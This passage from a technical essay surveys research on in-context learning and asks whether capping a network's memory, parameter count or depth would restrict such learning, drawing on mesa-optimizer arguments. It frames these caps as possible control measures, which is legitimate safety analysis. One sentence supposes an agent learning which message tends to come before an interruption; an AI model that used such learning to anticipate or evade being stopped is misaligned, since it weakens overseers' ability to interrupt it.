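This is 400 times the size of the LSTM's state, although the two networks have similar numbers of weights. If both read the pixels and labels directly, the LSTM has about 3.4 million weights and the transformer about 4 million.

Closing the gap by making the LSTM bigger takes a very large number of weights, because every unit connects to every other. An LSTM with as much state as the transformer would need 102,400 units and about 42 billion weights for its recurrent connections alone. *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2021) had already identified this as a weakness of ordinary recurrent networks. A network with $N$ units has on the order of $N$ numbers to hold what it learns during a task and $N^2$ weights to store the learning procedure. It can therefore retain little from the task, while its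 weights have ample capacity to memorize peculiarities of the training tasks.

VSML (Variable Shared Meta Learning) reverses these proportions, with about 2,400 weights and 257,200 state variables. Kirsch and Schmidhuber replaced each weight in an ordinary neural network with a tiny LSTM. These LSTMs all share the same weights, but each has its own state. They pass messages forward, from the image towards the prediction, and backward, from the error towards the image. The states serve the role of an ordinary network's weights, and the shared weights contain the rule for updating the states.

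They first showed that such a network could imitate backpropagation, the standard method of working out how each weight should change. After they trained it to copy the method's updates, it learned MNIST to 90% accuracy and Fashion-MNIST to 80%, with no gradient calculations at test time. They then trained another version from scratch to be accurate over a sequence of MNIST examples. It also learned Fashion-MNIST, whereas an ordinary recurrent network trained the same way overfitted heavily to MNIST. Their version learned differently from gradient descent. When they showed it each digit twice in a row, it was nearly always right the second time, even if it had been wrong the first.

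VSML's large state may not be the only reason for its success, because its shared update rule also excludes some solutions that work without inner learning. Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, gives the example of bandits whose first arm has a much higher reward than the second. An ordinary recurrent network trained on these can learn to pull the first arm whatever rewards it gets. This fixed rule is optimal in training but fails if the better arm is elsewhere. A network that applies the same update rule to every arm has no built-in way to favor the first, so it has to use the rewards to identify the better arm. In this example, the ordinary network has enough memory for inner learning, but training doesn't require it.

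Kirsch and colleagues' main experiment on memory therefore needed recurrent networks with large states but without VSML's built-in symmetries. One was an LSTM whose memory is a matrix instead of a list, so it grows with the square of the layer's width. Another was a grid of small LSTMs with shared weights that received the image through an extra trained layer, which breaks the symmetry between pixels. The largest grid had 576 LSTMs of 64 units each, or 36,864 hidden values. The researchers varied the settings that most affected state size in each architecture. At a given state size, the architectures learned new tasks about equally well, although their parameter counts differed widely, and parameter count predicted performance less well than state size did. This is fairly good evidence against the idea that attention has a unique ability to learn, at least on these tasks.

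### Room in memory is not the whole explanation

It is tempting to conclude that the LSTM had run out of space. A counting argument shows when that must happen. A state of $b$ bits can be in at most $2^b$ different configurations. If a network has to remember $n$ labels, each with $V$ possible values, there are $V^n$ combinations to tell apart, so perfect recall requires

$$b \geq n \log_2 V$$

This lower bound holds for every architecture. For the ten random pairs, it is about 33 bits, plus whatever is needed to recognize the ten images. The LSTM failed this test even though its 512 numbers, at 32 bits each, can hold 16,384 bits, far more than the test required.

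The LSTM may have been short of memory on some tests, including MNIST itself. The best version of the gradient descent learner was a linear classifier, which needs one weight for each combination of the 3,072 input values and ten labels, or 30,720 in all. These do not fit into 512 numbers unless the network compresses the images first. On the random pairs, however, the LSTM failed to use the memory it had.

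The likely reason is that training is difficult. Kirsch and colleagues report that LSTMs with more than 256 units were harder to optimize, and even the transformers often got stuck. In one experiment with 65,536 tasks, the loss hardly fell for about 35,000 steps, then dropped suddenly as the network began to learn from its examples. More tasks made this plateau longer, and some runs were still on it when training ended after 50,000 steps. Larger batches shortened the plateau, and using the same label permutation for part of each batch removed it by giving the network something easy to memorize first. Both the transformer and the LSTM in the table were trained with this trick, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But failing to learn within a fixed number of training steps is weak evidence that an architecture cannot learn.

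The same difficulty affects the best-known earlier comparison, *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022). Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained networks on sequences of eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth character to classify. A character always had the same label in training, so the network could either memorize the labels or copy them from earlier in the sequence. The test sequences contained two kinds of character the network had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so the network could find the answer only in the sequence. Transformers learned to do this if there were many different training characters and they tended to appear in clusters, as words do in natural text. Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, never rose above chance, although the researchers matched them to the transformers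 in depth, width and parameter count and searched widely for good training settings.

Memorizing the labels does not explain the recurrent networks' poor results, because they were also worse than the transformers at recalling memorized labels. State size partly explains the result. At equal depth and width, a standard transformer's state is larger than an LSTM's by a factor equal to the sequence length, which was 17 here (eight images, eight labels and the final image). Still, the test required the network to remember only two kinds of character, and an LSTM with 12 layers of 64 units should have room for that.

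Later work showed that Chan and colleagues' negative result does not hold in general. In *Is attention required for ICL?*, Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) trained thirteen architectures on three simpler kinds of task: recalling pairs of symbols, fitting a linear function, and sorting points into clusters. Every sequence was a new problem, so memorizing answers did not help. All thirteen learned in context, including three traditional recurrent networks. On the harder versions, transformers and some newer recurrent designs did clearly better. The traditional networks sometimes came close, but only with a few combinations of training settings, and their average results were much worse.

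Lee and colleagues also tested the networks with many more examples than they had seen in training. The transformers often deteriorated sharply, while the traditional recurrent networks held up better. On linear regression, LSTMs had been behind at the training length but became competitive at these longer lengths. Whether attention or recurrence does better can therefore depend on how many examples the network is given.

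### Three jobs for a memory

Enlarging a network's state does not always improve its recall. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) measured how many items five networks could recall with at least 99% accuracy from a sequence of 32 elements. A transformer recalled all ten items in the largest test. Gated linear attention, which compresses the past into a fixed-size state, recalled nine, and a simpler linear transformer recalled three. Two versions of Mamba, a modern recurrent design, recalled one each, even though one had a state dimension of 64 and the other only 16. All the results were below a theoretical limit based on the number of bits in the state. How close a network gets to that limit depends on how it writes to its memory and reads from it.

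In *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026) explain these differences by separating three things a memory has to do. They compare attention with state-space models, a family of recurrent networks that includes Mamba. At each step, a state-space model multiplies its old state by a factor that determines how much of it to keep, then adds a term computed from recent inputs.

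In their problem, a sequence contains inputs $x$ and outcomes $y$. A hidden vector $\theta$, fixed for the whole sequence, determines how inputs lead to outcomes, apart from some noise. An outcome may come from an earlier input, and $\rho(s)$ is the position of the input that produced outcome $s$. The best possible prediction of the next outcome has the form

$$\hat y_{t+1} = x_{\rho(t+1)}^{\top}\,\hat\theta_t, \qquad \hat\theta_t = \sum_{s \leq t} K_{t,s}\; x_{\rho(s)}\, y_s$$

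To compute it, a network has to match each outcome $y_s$ with the input that produced it, which the researchers call assembling evidence. It then has to combine these pairs, with suitable weights $K_{t,s}$, into an estimate $\hat\theta_t$, which they call maintaining a belief. It also has to find the past input $x_{\rho(t+1)}$ to which the estimate now applies, which they call addressing. They measure performance by regret, here the total squared error over $T$ steps beyond that of the ideal predictor. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the average excess error shrinks towards zero, but if it grows in proportion to $T$, the network never gets close to ideal.

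#### Maintaining a belief

When each outcome comes from the current input, the belief is the only difficult part. In the simplest versions of attention and state-space models, the weight on a piece of evidence can depend only on its age. This kind of attention does best by averaging equally over a window of recent evidence. The state-space model does best by letting old evidence fade exponentially, and its regret then matches the lowest possible for any method with this restriction. Attention's regret is at least $2/\sqrt{3}$ times as large, or about 15% more, even with the best choice of window.

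Real networks can escape this restriction through extra layers and normalization, but the same preferences appeared when the researchers trained single layers of two practical designs, Mamba-2 and the type of transformer used in LLaMA, Meta's family of open language models. On a task where the ideal was to weight all evidence equally, Mamba-2 had 1.9 times the transformer's regret. On a task where old evidence should fade, the transformer had 4.3 times Mamba-2's regret. Both gaps largely closed when the researchers chose starting weights that favoured the other pattern, so both designs could represent either solution but differed in which one they learned easily.

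#### Assembling evidence

In the next case, outcomes arrive $K$ steps late, so the network must both retain past inputs and pair each outcome with the right one. A state-space model can do this in one layer with a short convolution, a filter that combines the last $K+1$ inputs. It can then add each pair to its running estimate and no longer needs to store it. Attention needs two layers and must keep a window of past inputs for the averaging as well as the pairing. Arda and colleagues prove that, at any fixed depth, this window must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$ to achieve the same rate of regret, whatever the network's width. For short delays, the state-space model therefore needs strictly less memory.

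The test was a bandit problem with 30 arms and feedback delayed by 16 steps, scored so that 0 means ignoring the history and 1 means matching the ideal. Two-layer transformers and Mamba-2 networks improved only when their first layer could reach back far enough to include the delayed input. The smallest transformer to score above 0.8 used 5.2 times as much memory as the smallest Mamba-2 network to do so.

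#### Addressing the right item

The last case reverses the advantage. Each input comes with one of $R$ keys, and the next outcome depends on the most recent input that had the same key. The keys come in random order, so the network has to search its memory by content and can't just count back a fixed number of steps.

Softmax attention is well suited to this. It compares the current key with all the stored ones and turns the matches into weights that sum to 1, exaggerating their differences so that the best match can get nearly all the weight. The network needs only enough width to tell the keys apart, which grows like $\log R$. A state-space model has to keep every candidate separately in its state, because any of the keys could come next. Arda and colleagues prove that this takes a width at least proportional to $R/\log R$, and they construct a network that does it with a width proportional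 to $R$. Doubling the number of keys therefore adds a fixed amount to the width that attention needs, but roughly doubles what the state-space model needs. This exponential advantage is in width, not total memory, because the transformer still has to store the past inputs that it searches.

Earlier lower bounds count bits and assume that the numbers in the state have finite precision. The new bound doesn't need this assumption, but it covers only models that adjust their forgetting to the input in the first layer alone. This excludes Mamba-2, which does so in every layer, and LSTMs, whose gates depend on the previous state as well as the input. The experiments are therefore important, because they test Mamba-2 directly. As the number of keys rose from 8 to 128, the width a two-layer transformer needed to score 0.8 stayed between 10 and 24. The width Mamba-2 needed grew rapidly, and in some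 cases no tested width was enough.

Attention without softmax also did badly. In theory, linear attention of any fixed depth and any width has regret proportional to the length of this task. In the tests, a transformer with its softmax removed stayed far below the ideal. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, found a related difference in ordinary regression, where softmax attention benefited much more than linear attention when the final question resembled recent examples more than old ones. This was probably because softmax attention could concentrate on the most informative examples.

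Their work also shows why the number of stored examples can overstate what a network knows. If neighbouring examples are correlated, they partly repeat one another. For a question unrelated to the examples, $\ell$ weakly correlated examples are worth only as much to linear attention as

$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,\ell$$

independent ones, where $\rho$ is now the amount of noise and $k_2$ measures the correlation, starting at 1 when there is none. With no noise and $k_2 = 2$, a hundred examples are worth fifty. The transformer stores just as many keys and values in either case.

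These distinctions help explain Kirsch and colleagues' results. Their image tasks require a network to associate many inputs with labels and later retrieve the relevant association, which is close to addressing. An ordinary recurrent network needs a large state to do this, and a transformer has one by design. A two-armed bandit mainly requires the network to maintain a belief about the arms, which small recurrent networks do well.

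### Is recurrence a restriction?

A rule requiring recurrence instead of attention would prevent little inner learning. VSML is recurrent and learned better than the transformer. Developers can also give a recurrent network a separate memory to search. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) describes an LSTM with a key-value memory, trained on episodes with 14 examples each. Its accuracy on new questions stayed between 80% and 83% when it was given 14 to 40 examples. A transformer's accuracy fell when the number of examples was very different from that in training.

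A cap on the total size of the state is a more precise restriction, since it applies to every architecture. But inner learning can work with a small state if training teaches the network what to keep. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, built an agent that uses attention over at most its last 32 steps. At the end of each block of 32 steps, it summarizes everything so far in 1,024 numbers and carries only that summary into the next block. In one task, the agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a hidden key and then a door, and does better if it remembers where they are.

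The researchers trained the agent on tasks of 500 steps and then ran it for 4,000 with its weights fixed. It maintained its performance using about 1% of the memory that a transformer with the full history would need. In these long tests, it finished ahead of every alternative, including that transformer, whose performance deteriorated. Erasing the summary removed the benefit, and inserting a summary from another task steered the agent towards that task's solution. The agent evidently stored what it had learned in the summary's 1,024 numbers. A developer who replaced full attention with this kind of memory to limit inner learning would have made that learning last longer.

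A small state limits how many separate things a network can learn and later look up. For example, an assistant without outside storage might be unable to keep track of the habits of thousands of users. That restriction could be useful, but it would hardly stop an agent from learning, partway through an episode, which message tends to come before an interruption. This is a single association, and any state large enough for useful work would have room for it.

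## Parameter count: small networks can be pushed toward general rules

Outer training sets the weights before an episode begins, whereas working memory fills during the episode. The weights may hold a list of known tasks, a procedure for learning new ones, or both. The list gets longer with every task in the training set, while the procedure stays roughly the same size. So if a developer shrinks the network, the list is likely to stop fitting before the procedure does.

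### What a list of tasks costs

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much small transformers can store by training them on sequences of random tokens. Random sequences contain no pattern, so a network can predict them better than chance only if it has stored them. The amount stored rose with the size of the dataset, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that recent estimates range from 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

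Suppose eight numbers define each task and 8 bits are enough for each number, for a total of 64 bits per task. A transformer with four layers of width 64 has about 200,000 weights in those layers. At 3.6 bits each, they can hold 720,000 bits, or about 11,000 tasks. Eight layers of width 128 have about 1.6 million weights, enough for about 89,000 tasks. These are upper limits, because the network also needs weights to compare the current examples with the stored tasks. A procedure that works out the eight numbers from the examples doesn't need to store the tasks, so it takes the same space for a hundred tasks as for a million.

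### Regression with a limited set of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers of these two shapes on tasks of this kind. Each task is a hidden vector $w$ of eight numbers. The network receives up to 16 inputs $x$, each with an outcome $y = w^\top x$ plus noise, and has to predict each outcome before it is given. The researchers drew a fixed set of $M$ vectors for training but generated new inputs and noise every time. They then tested the networks on vectors not in the set.

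There are two ideal strategies to compare the networks with. One is task identification, which estimates $w$ as a weighted average of the stored vectors:

$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\, e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}$$

Here $E_i$ is the total squared error that the stored vector $w_i$ makes on the examples so far, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. After a few examples, nearly all the weight falls on the vector that fits best. No strategy does better on the training tasks, but on a new task the answer can only be a blend of old ones. The other strategy is ridge regression, a standard formula that computes $w$ directly from the matrix of inputs $X$ and the outcomes $y$:

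$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

It uses no stored tasks and is the best strategy when $w$ could be any vector from the underlying distribution.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the eight-layer network behaved like task identification. With more tasks, it moved gradually toward ridge regression. To find the task-diversity threshold, the researchers gave the networks more training sequences without adding tasks. Below the threshold, the extra training brought the network closer to task identification, while above it the network moved closer to ridge regression, even though task identification would have scored better on the training tasks. The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for the eight-layer network and between 2,048 and 4,096 for the four-layer one.

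Making the four-layer network wider or deeper raised its threshold. Widening the eight-layer network did not, and Raventós and colleagues suggest that it was already big enough that capacity no longer mattered. Stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero during training, lowered the eight-layer network's threshold but also made its predictions worse.

It is unclear whether the networks had run out of room, because the storage estimate above is uncertain. By that estimate, a list of tasks at the threshold would fill between 18% and 37% of either network, leaving room to spare. But Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured 0.785 bits per parameter in small two-layer transformers that had to memorize random labels. At that rate, the two networks could hold about 2,500 and 19,000 tasks, which is where their thresholds were.

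Another result from Raventós and colleagues is harder to explain by storage. They trained a larger network, with 12 layers, on vectors of 8, 16 and 32 numbers, and the threshold rose from roughly $2^{14}$ tasks to $2^{15}$ and then $2^{16}$. Longer vectors take more space to store, so the threshold should have fallen if it were the point at which the list stopped fitting. To test whether the network might be storing the tasks imprecisely and giving blurred answers, they compared it with a version of task identification that had the best possible amount of blur. The network still did better on new tasks.

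### Loss against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* offers an account in which size matters without any hard limit on storage. It treats the trained network as a weighted average of two predictors. $M$ identifies the task from a stored list, and $G$ works for any task from the underlying distribution, as ridge regression does. The weights in this average are the probabilities that a Bayesian reasoner would give to each predictor after seeing the training data. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of their odds has two parts:

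$$\log \frac{P(M \mid \text{data})}{P(G \mid \text{data})} = \log \frac{P(\text{data} \mid M)}{P(\text{data} \mid G)} + \log \frac{P(M)}{P(G)}$$

The first part is the evidence from training. A predictor with a lower loss gives the training data a higher probability, and $M$ nearly always has the lower loss on the training tasks. Let $\Delta L(D)$ be its average advantage in loss with $D$ tasks. An ideal reasoner would gain this much evidence at each of $N$ training steps, or $N\,\Delta L(D)$ in total. But networks learn with diminishing returns, and their loss typically falls as a power of the amount of training, so the paper replaces $N$ with $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$, where $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are constants that depend on the network and the problem.

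The second part is the preference that exists before any training. The paper assumes that networks favour simple solutions and gives a predictor of complexity $K$ a prior probability proportional to $2^{-K^\beta}$. $K$ is the length of the shortest program for the predictor, which the researchers estimate by compressing its code and data with standard file compressors. The data for $M$ include the list of tasks, so its complexity grows with $D$. The exponent $\beta$ determines how much complexity counts against a predictor in a particular network. The log odds $\eta$ are then

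$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(D) \;-\; \ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big)$$

and the weight on $M$ is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$. Early in training $N$ is small, the second term dominates and the network generalizes. As training goes on, the evidence for $M$ accumulates until it outweighs the penalty. Setting $\eta = 0$ gives the training time at which the network switches to the stored list:

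$$N^* = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big)}{\gamma\, \Delta L(D)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

Adding tasks delays the switch because it lengthens the list, which increases the penalty, and makes the list less useful. A long enough list covers the space so densely that both predictors give nearly the same answers. The delay therefore grows faster than the number of tasks, and a run of ordinary length may end before the switch happens.

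$\beta$ captures the effect of network size. When the researchers widened the feed-forward layers, the networks relied more on stored tasks, and the value of $\beta$ that best fitted their behaviour fell. Suppose $G$ compresses to 1,000 bits and $M$ to 10,000. The difference $K_M^\beta - K_G^\beta$ is 1,334 with $\beta = 0.8$ and 188 with $\beta = 0.6$. If $\alpha = 0.5$ and nothing else changes, the network with the lower $\beta$ switches to the stored list about 50 times sooner. Making a network narrower raises $\beta$ and prolongs the period in which the network generalizes.

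The researchers fitted only the three constants, and the formula then predicted the networks' outputs very closely in three kinds of problem, including the regression tasks. But they fitted $\beta$ to the networks' behaviour and did not measure it separately. So the claim that wider networks penalize complexity less summarizes how the networks behaved, and does not explain what in a wide network causes this.

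The account also differs from Raventós and colleagues' findings above the threshold. They found that more training only brought the network closer to ridge regression, and that quadrupling the training of their smaller network did not move its threshold. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* reports that, in an urn problem where the network estimates the mix of balls, it slowly drifts back toward stored tasks even when there are many of them. The two findings are compatible if the drift is slow enough. As $\Delta L(D)$ approaches zero, $N^*$ grows without limit, so no practical amount of training would reach $N^*$.

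### A race between circuits

A network may also generalize because the circuit for generalizing happens to form first. Nguyen and Reddy worked out how this can happen in a one-layer transformer that had to label an item shown with its label earlier in the sequence. The feed-forward part could memorize the labels, while the attention part could learn to copy them from the sequence. Both parts learn from errors, so as the feed-forward part memorizes and errors decrease, the attention part learns more slowly. If memorization is nearly perfect before copying has developed, copying never develops.

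Capacity also matters in their theory, although speed decided the outcome in their network. If the feed-forward part is too small to memorize every label, some error always remains, so the attention part eventually learns to copy, however long it takes.

Gibson and colleagues found both effects in one network. Below the lower of their two thresholds, about 94 random processes, the network never learned to count transitions. To test whether this resulted from a race between memorization and counting, they slowed the learning of the counting circuit without changing the architecture, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by giving part of the network the identity of the process in use, the threshold rose tenfold. Among 64 training runs with 94 processes, some learned to count early and the rest never did, as expected if a small lead decides the race.

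The upper threshold was about 7,000 processes, and a rough calculation suggests that this one does reflect a lack of capacity. Each process has ten states and so 90 independent probabilities. A two-layer transformer of width 64 has about 100,000 weights if its layers have the usual proportions. At 3.6 bits per weight, the network has 43 bits for each probability with 94 processes, far more than it needs, but only about half a bit with 7,000. However, the 7,000 figure is an extrapolation from how long the network kept counting before it switched to stored tables, and another estimate gave about 5,000.

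It also matters which part of the network is small, and a cap on total parameters does not control that. Gibson and colleagues varied two parts of a simplified version of the circuit for stored tasks. Adding a layer to the part that reads the sequence hardly changed the upper threshold, but removing one hidden layer from the part that turns the task's identity into predictions lowered the threshold by a factor of ten.

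Song and Ye's results help connect capacity with speed. They trained two-layer transformers on half of the table for division modulo a prime number and tested them on the other half. This task involves no inner learning, because the network learns a single rule in its weights, but the network can still memorize or generalize. The smallest networks learned neither the training half nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones learned the rule at once, even when they had more than enough measured capacity to memorize the training half. Even larger ones memorized first and learned the rule later, a delay known as grokking.

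The researchers separately timed how long each network took to memorize random labels with the same information content. The time depended mainly on $f$, the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill:

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.07\, e^{11.1 f}$$

Memorization takes about 37 passes through the training set if the data fill a tenth of the network's capacity, and about 3,100 if they fill half. As networks get smaller, memorization therefore becomes slow well before it becomes impossible. Learning the rule also takes longer, but the increase is less steep, so below a certain size networks learn the rule first. Across ten primes, the size at which the two times were equal closely tracked the size at which networks began to memorize first, but was typically about 48% higher.

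Nguyen and Reddy presented speed as the alternative explanation to capacity. Nobody has tested whether Song and Ye's formula also holds for inner learning. If it does, the two explanations largely overlap, because capacity helps determine speed.

### Three ranges of size

For a given set of training tasks, these results suggest three ranges of network size. The smallest networks can store neither the list nor the procedure. Mid-sized networks learn the procedure because the list either does not fit or takes too long to learn. Large networks can store the list. The boundaries between these ranges rise with the number of tasks, and longer training can cause a network near the upper boundary to start using its list.

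Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, report an extreme case of the shift from the middle range to the upper one. They trained transformers on single-digit addition and subtraction but left out the four problems that combine 5 and 7. They widened a one-layer network until it could learn arithmetic at all, which took 1,460 parameters. This network answered all four missing problems correctly in ten attempts each. Networks with 5,260 to 10.6 million parameters learned every training problem but scored zero on the missing ones, although the one with 5,260 briefly got a couple of the additions right early in training. The smallest network also failed to memorize 50 capital cities, which the larger ones learned perfectly.

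Four sums are very little evidence, and the researchers reported each network's best result during training on an evaluation that included those sums. On sums involving numbers from 10 to 19, the smallest network scored 0% in addition and 4.75% in subtraction, so it had learned to fill in sums missing from its training range more than it had learned to add. When the researchers trained the networks on sums and capitals together, none solved the missing sums, and the smallest did badly on everything. As in Song and Ye's experiment, all the learning occurred through changes to the weights.

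He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) studied inner learning in *Learning to grok*. Each task was a rule $z = ax + by$ modulo 29, with $a$ and $b$ hidden, and the network had to work out $z$ from up to 32 examples. They trained transformers with two, four and six layers. With 256 training tasks, the two-layer network failed to learn new tasks from examples. The four-layer network could do so and kept the ability to the end of training. The six-layer network acquired the ability and then lost it as training continued, which the researchers attribute to its excess capacity for memorizing.

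With more training tasks, the two-layer network solved some new ones, but by a cruder method. If an earlier example showed that $(1, 2)$ gives 5, it could infer that $(3, 6)$ gives 15, because the new input is three times the old one. The four-layer network could also add examples together, so it could handle inputs that were not multiples of any earlier example. The two-layer network never went through a stage of recognizing stored tasks and applying them to new inputs, and its accuracy on the training tasks fell sharply as it began to solve new ones.

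He et al. attribute this to low capacity, but storage cannot have been the problem. Each layer was 512 wide, so two layers have about 6 million weights, which can store about 22 million bits. Even the complete answer tables for 512 tasks would take only about 2 million bits. The two-layer network probably lacked enough successive steps of computation. The experiment is good evidence that a network can be too limited for either strategy, but weaker evidence that parameter count is the cause.

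A large network can fit the training data without learning the general procedure, because many other settings of its weights fit equally well. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) shows this exactly for a single layer of simplified attention with 110 trainable weights. When the model was trained on 10 regression tasks, its error on those tasks fell nearly to zero, but its error on new tasks grew. With 100 training tasks, the error on new tasks fell throughout training. Larger versions needed more tasks to generalize, but they also had a harder problem to learn, because this model's size is tied to the dimension of its inputs.

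### Language models, and the effect of a cap

The middle range is well established only for small transformers on synthetic tasks, where researchers can count the tasks and know the best strategy. Morris and colleagues come closest to extending it to ordinary text. They trained networks on larger and larger sets of short web passages, and the networks began to predict new passages better only once the training set exceeded their capacity. This supports the storage argument for text in general, but they did not test whether the networks had become better at learning from examples in the prompt.

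Large language models are far beyond that point. Morris and colleagues cite one with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 3.6 gigabytes. No realistic change in size would let such a model store all of its training text, although it can still store whatever is common in it. Larger size also seems to help language models learn in context, since *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* found that small ones could only recognize tasks while large ones could learn new mappings. Shrinking a language model may therefore weaken its inner learning simply by making it less capable. Nobody knows where the boundaries lie, partly because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks and count them.

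The experiments more closely resemble the case of a developer who trains a network on a limited collection of tasks. In that case, a parameter limit can favour the inner learning it was meant to prevent. Suppose the collection contains 8,192 of the regression tasks. This is below the threshold of the eight-layer network, which with enough training will come to rely on stored tasks and do poorly on others, but above the threshold of the four-layer network. Switching to the four-layer network cuts the number of weights by seven-eighths and produces a network that can learn regression tasks it has never seen. This agrees with Hubinger and colleagues' argument that pressure for compact policies favours general algorithms, although ridge regression involves no search and has no goal of its own. To keep the network dependent on stored tasks, the developer would do better to keep the network large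 and reduce the variety of training tasks.

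## Depth: how many steps of learning fit into one pass

A transformer's layers run one after another, each working on the results of the layers before it. The number of layers therefore limits how many successive steps the network can carry out in one pass from input to output, however wide it is. The two-layer network of He and colleagues probably had too few steps for its arithmetic tasks. A developer could cap the number of layers to restrict inner learning, but how much this would prevent depends on how many steps a given kind of learning needs.

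### One layer, one step of gradient descent

Gradient descent is the method that outer training uses to adjust weights, but it can also run inside a network whose weights stay fixed. A simple way of doing this comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax step, on regression tasks like those of Raventós and colleagues. In the simplest case, each outcome $y_i$ is the input $x_i$ times one hidden weight, and the network has to predict the outcome for a new input $x$. Gradient descent starts with a guess $w$ and repeatedly reduces the summed squared error:

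$$E(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \eta \sum_i (y_i - w x_i)\,x_i$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Take the points $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, which a weight of 2 fits exactly, and start with $w = 0$ and $\eta = 0.1$. The first step adds $0.1 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 1.0$. A weight of 1 leaves errors of 1 and 2, so the second step adds $0.1 \times (1 \times 1 + 2 \times 2) = 0.5$. The third adds 0.25. The weight goes from 0 to 1.0, 1.5 and 1.75, and each step halves the remaining distance to 2.

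An attention layer can do this without ever writing down $w$. It compares the new input with each example and adds up the examples' values in proportion to how well they match. In linear attention, the match can simply be the product $x_i x$. If the value is the example's remaining error $r_i$, the layer changes the prediction by

$$\eta \sum_i r_i\, x_i\, x$$

which is exactly how much a gradient step changes $wx$. For a new input of 3, the first layer moves the prediction from 0 to $0.1 \times (2 \times 1 \times 3 + 4 \times 2 \times 3) = 3$. It also reduces the errors stored with the examples from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, so the next layer can repeat the operation on what is left. The predictions after three layers are 3, 4.5 and 5.25, on the way to 6.

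Von Oswald and colleagues worked out these attention weights by hand and then checked whether training would find them. They trained a single linear attention layer on problems with ten unknown weights and ten examples. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best step size, and its weights matched the hand-made ones after a correction for scale. On inputs larger than those in training, the layer and the gradient step got worse together. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of linear attention can do no better than one gradient step on regression problems of this kind.

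Stacking layers gives more steps of learning, and trained five-layer networks did better than five steps of plain gradient descent. Their behaviour matched a variant of gradient descent that also shrinks the inputs along the directions in which they vary most, so that one step size suits all directions better.

The number of steps also depends on how the examples are arranged in tokens. The construction assumes that each token contains both an input and its outcome. When von Oswald and colleagues put them in separate tokens, a two-layer network matched only one gradient step, because its first layer had to join each input with its outcome. Arda and colleagues prove that a single layer of linear attention cannot make up for this separation with more width or a longer context.

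Von Oswald and colleagues call these networks mesa-optimizers. They fit Hubinger and colleagues' definition better than the bandit network does, because their layers reduce an identifiable error. But that error measures only how well the network fits the examples in its context, and a one-layer version computes a single weighted sum, which is hardly a search.

### Which algorithm the network resembles

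Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, trained ordinary transformers with 1 to 16 layers on regression problems with eight unknown weights and no noise. They compared the networks' predictions with those of textbook algorithms on contexts with too few examples to determine the answer, because the algorithms disagree there. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, but matched it poorly. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, which pulls the estimated weights toward zero. Networks with eight or more layers matched ordinary least squares, which here picks the smallest weights that fit the examples exactly.

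Width had a similar effect. Even with the best depth for each width, networks came close to ridge regression only when the width reached about 16 for problems with eight unknowns and about 32 for problems with sixteen. A deep network therefore also needs enough width to hold its intermediate results.

These changes of algorithm may be less distinct than they sound. In the example with two points, ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ gives a weight of $10/(5+\lambda)$, so for any number of gradient steps there is a penalty that gives the same answer. With more unknowns, the two methods give similar but not identical answers. The textbook algorithms in the comparison included one step of gradient descent but not several, so a network that took three or four steps could easily have looked like ridge regression.

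The layers might instead use a faster method than gradient descent. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use a second-order method, which also uses the error's curvature. The last column of the table applies one such method to the same two points. After the first step, it squares the remaining relative error at each step, while gradient descent halves it.

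| Steps | Weight from gradient descent | Ridge penalty that gives the same weight | Weight from a second-order method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 5.00 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.500 | 1.67 | 1.500 |
| 3 | 1.750 | 0.71 | 1.875 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 0.33 | 1.992 |

If the second-order account is right, counting layers as gradient steps underestimates how much a shallow network can learn in one pass.

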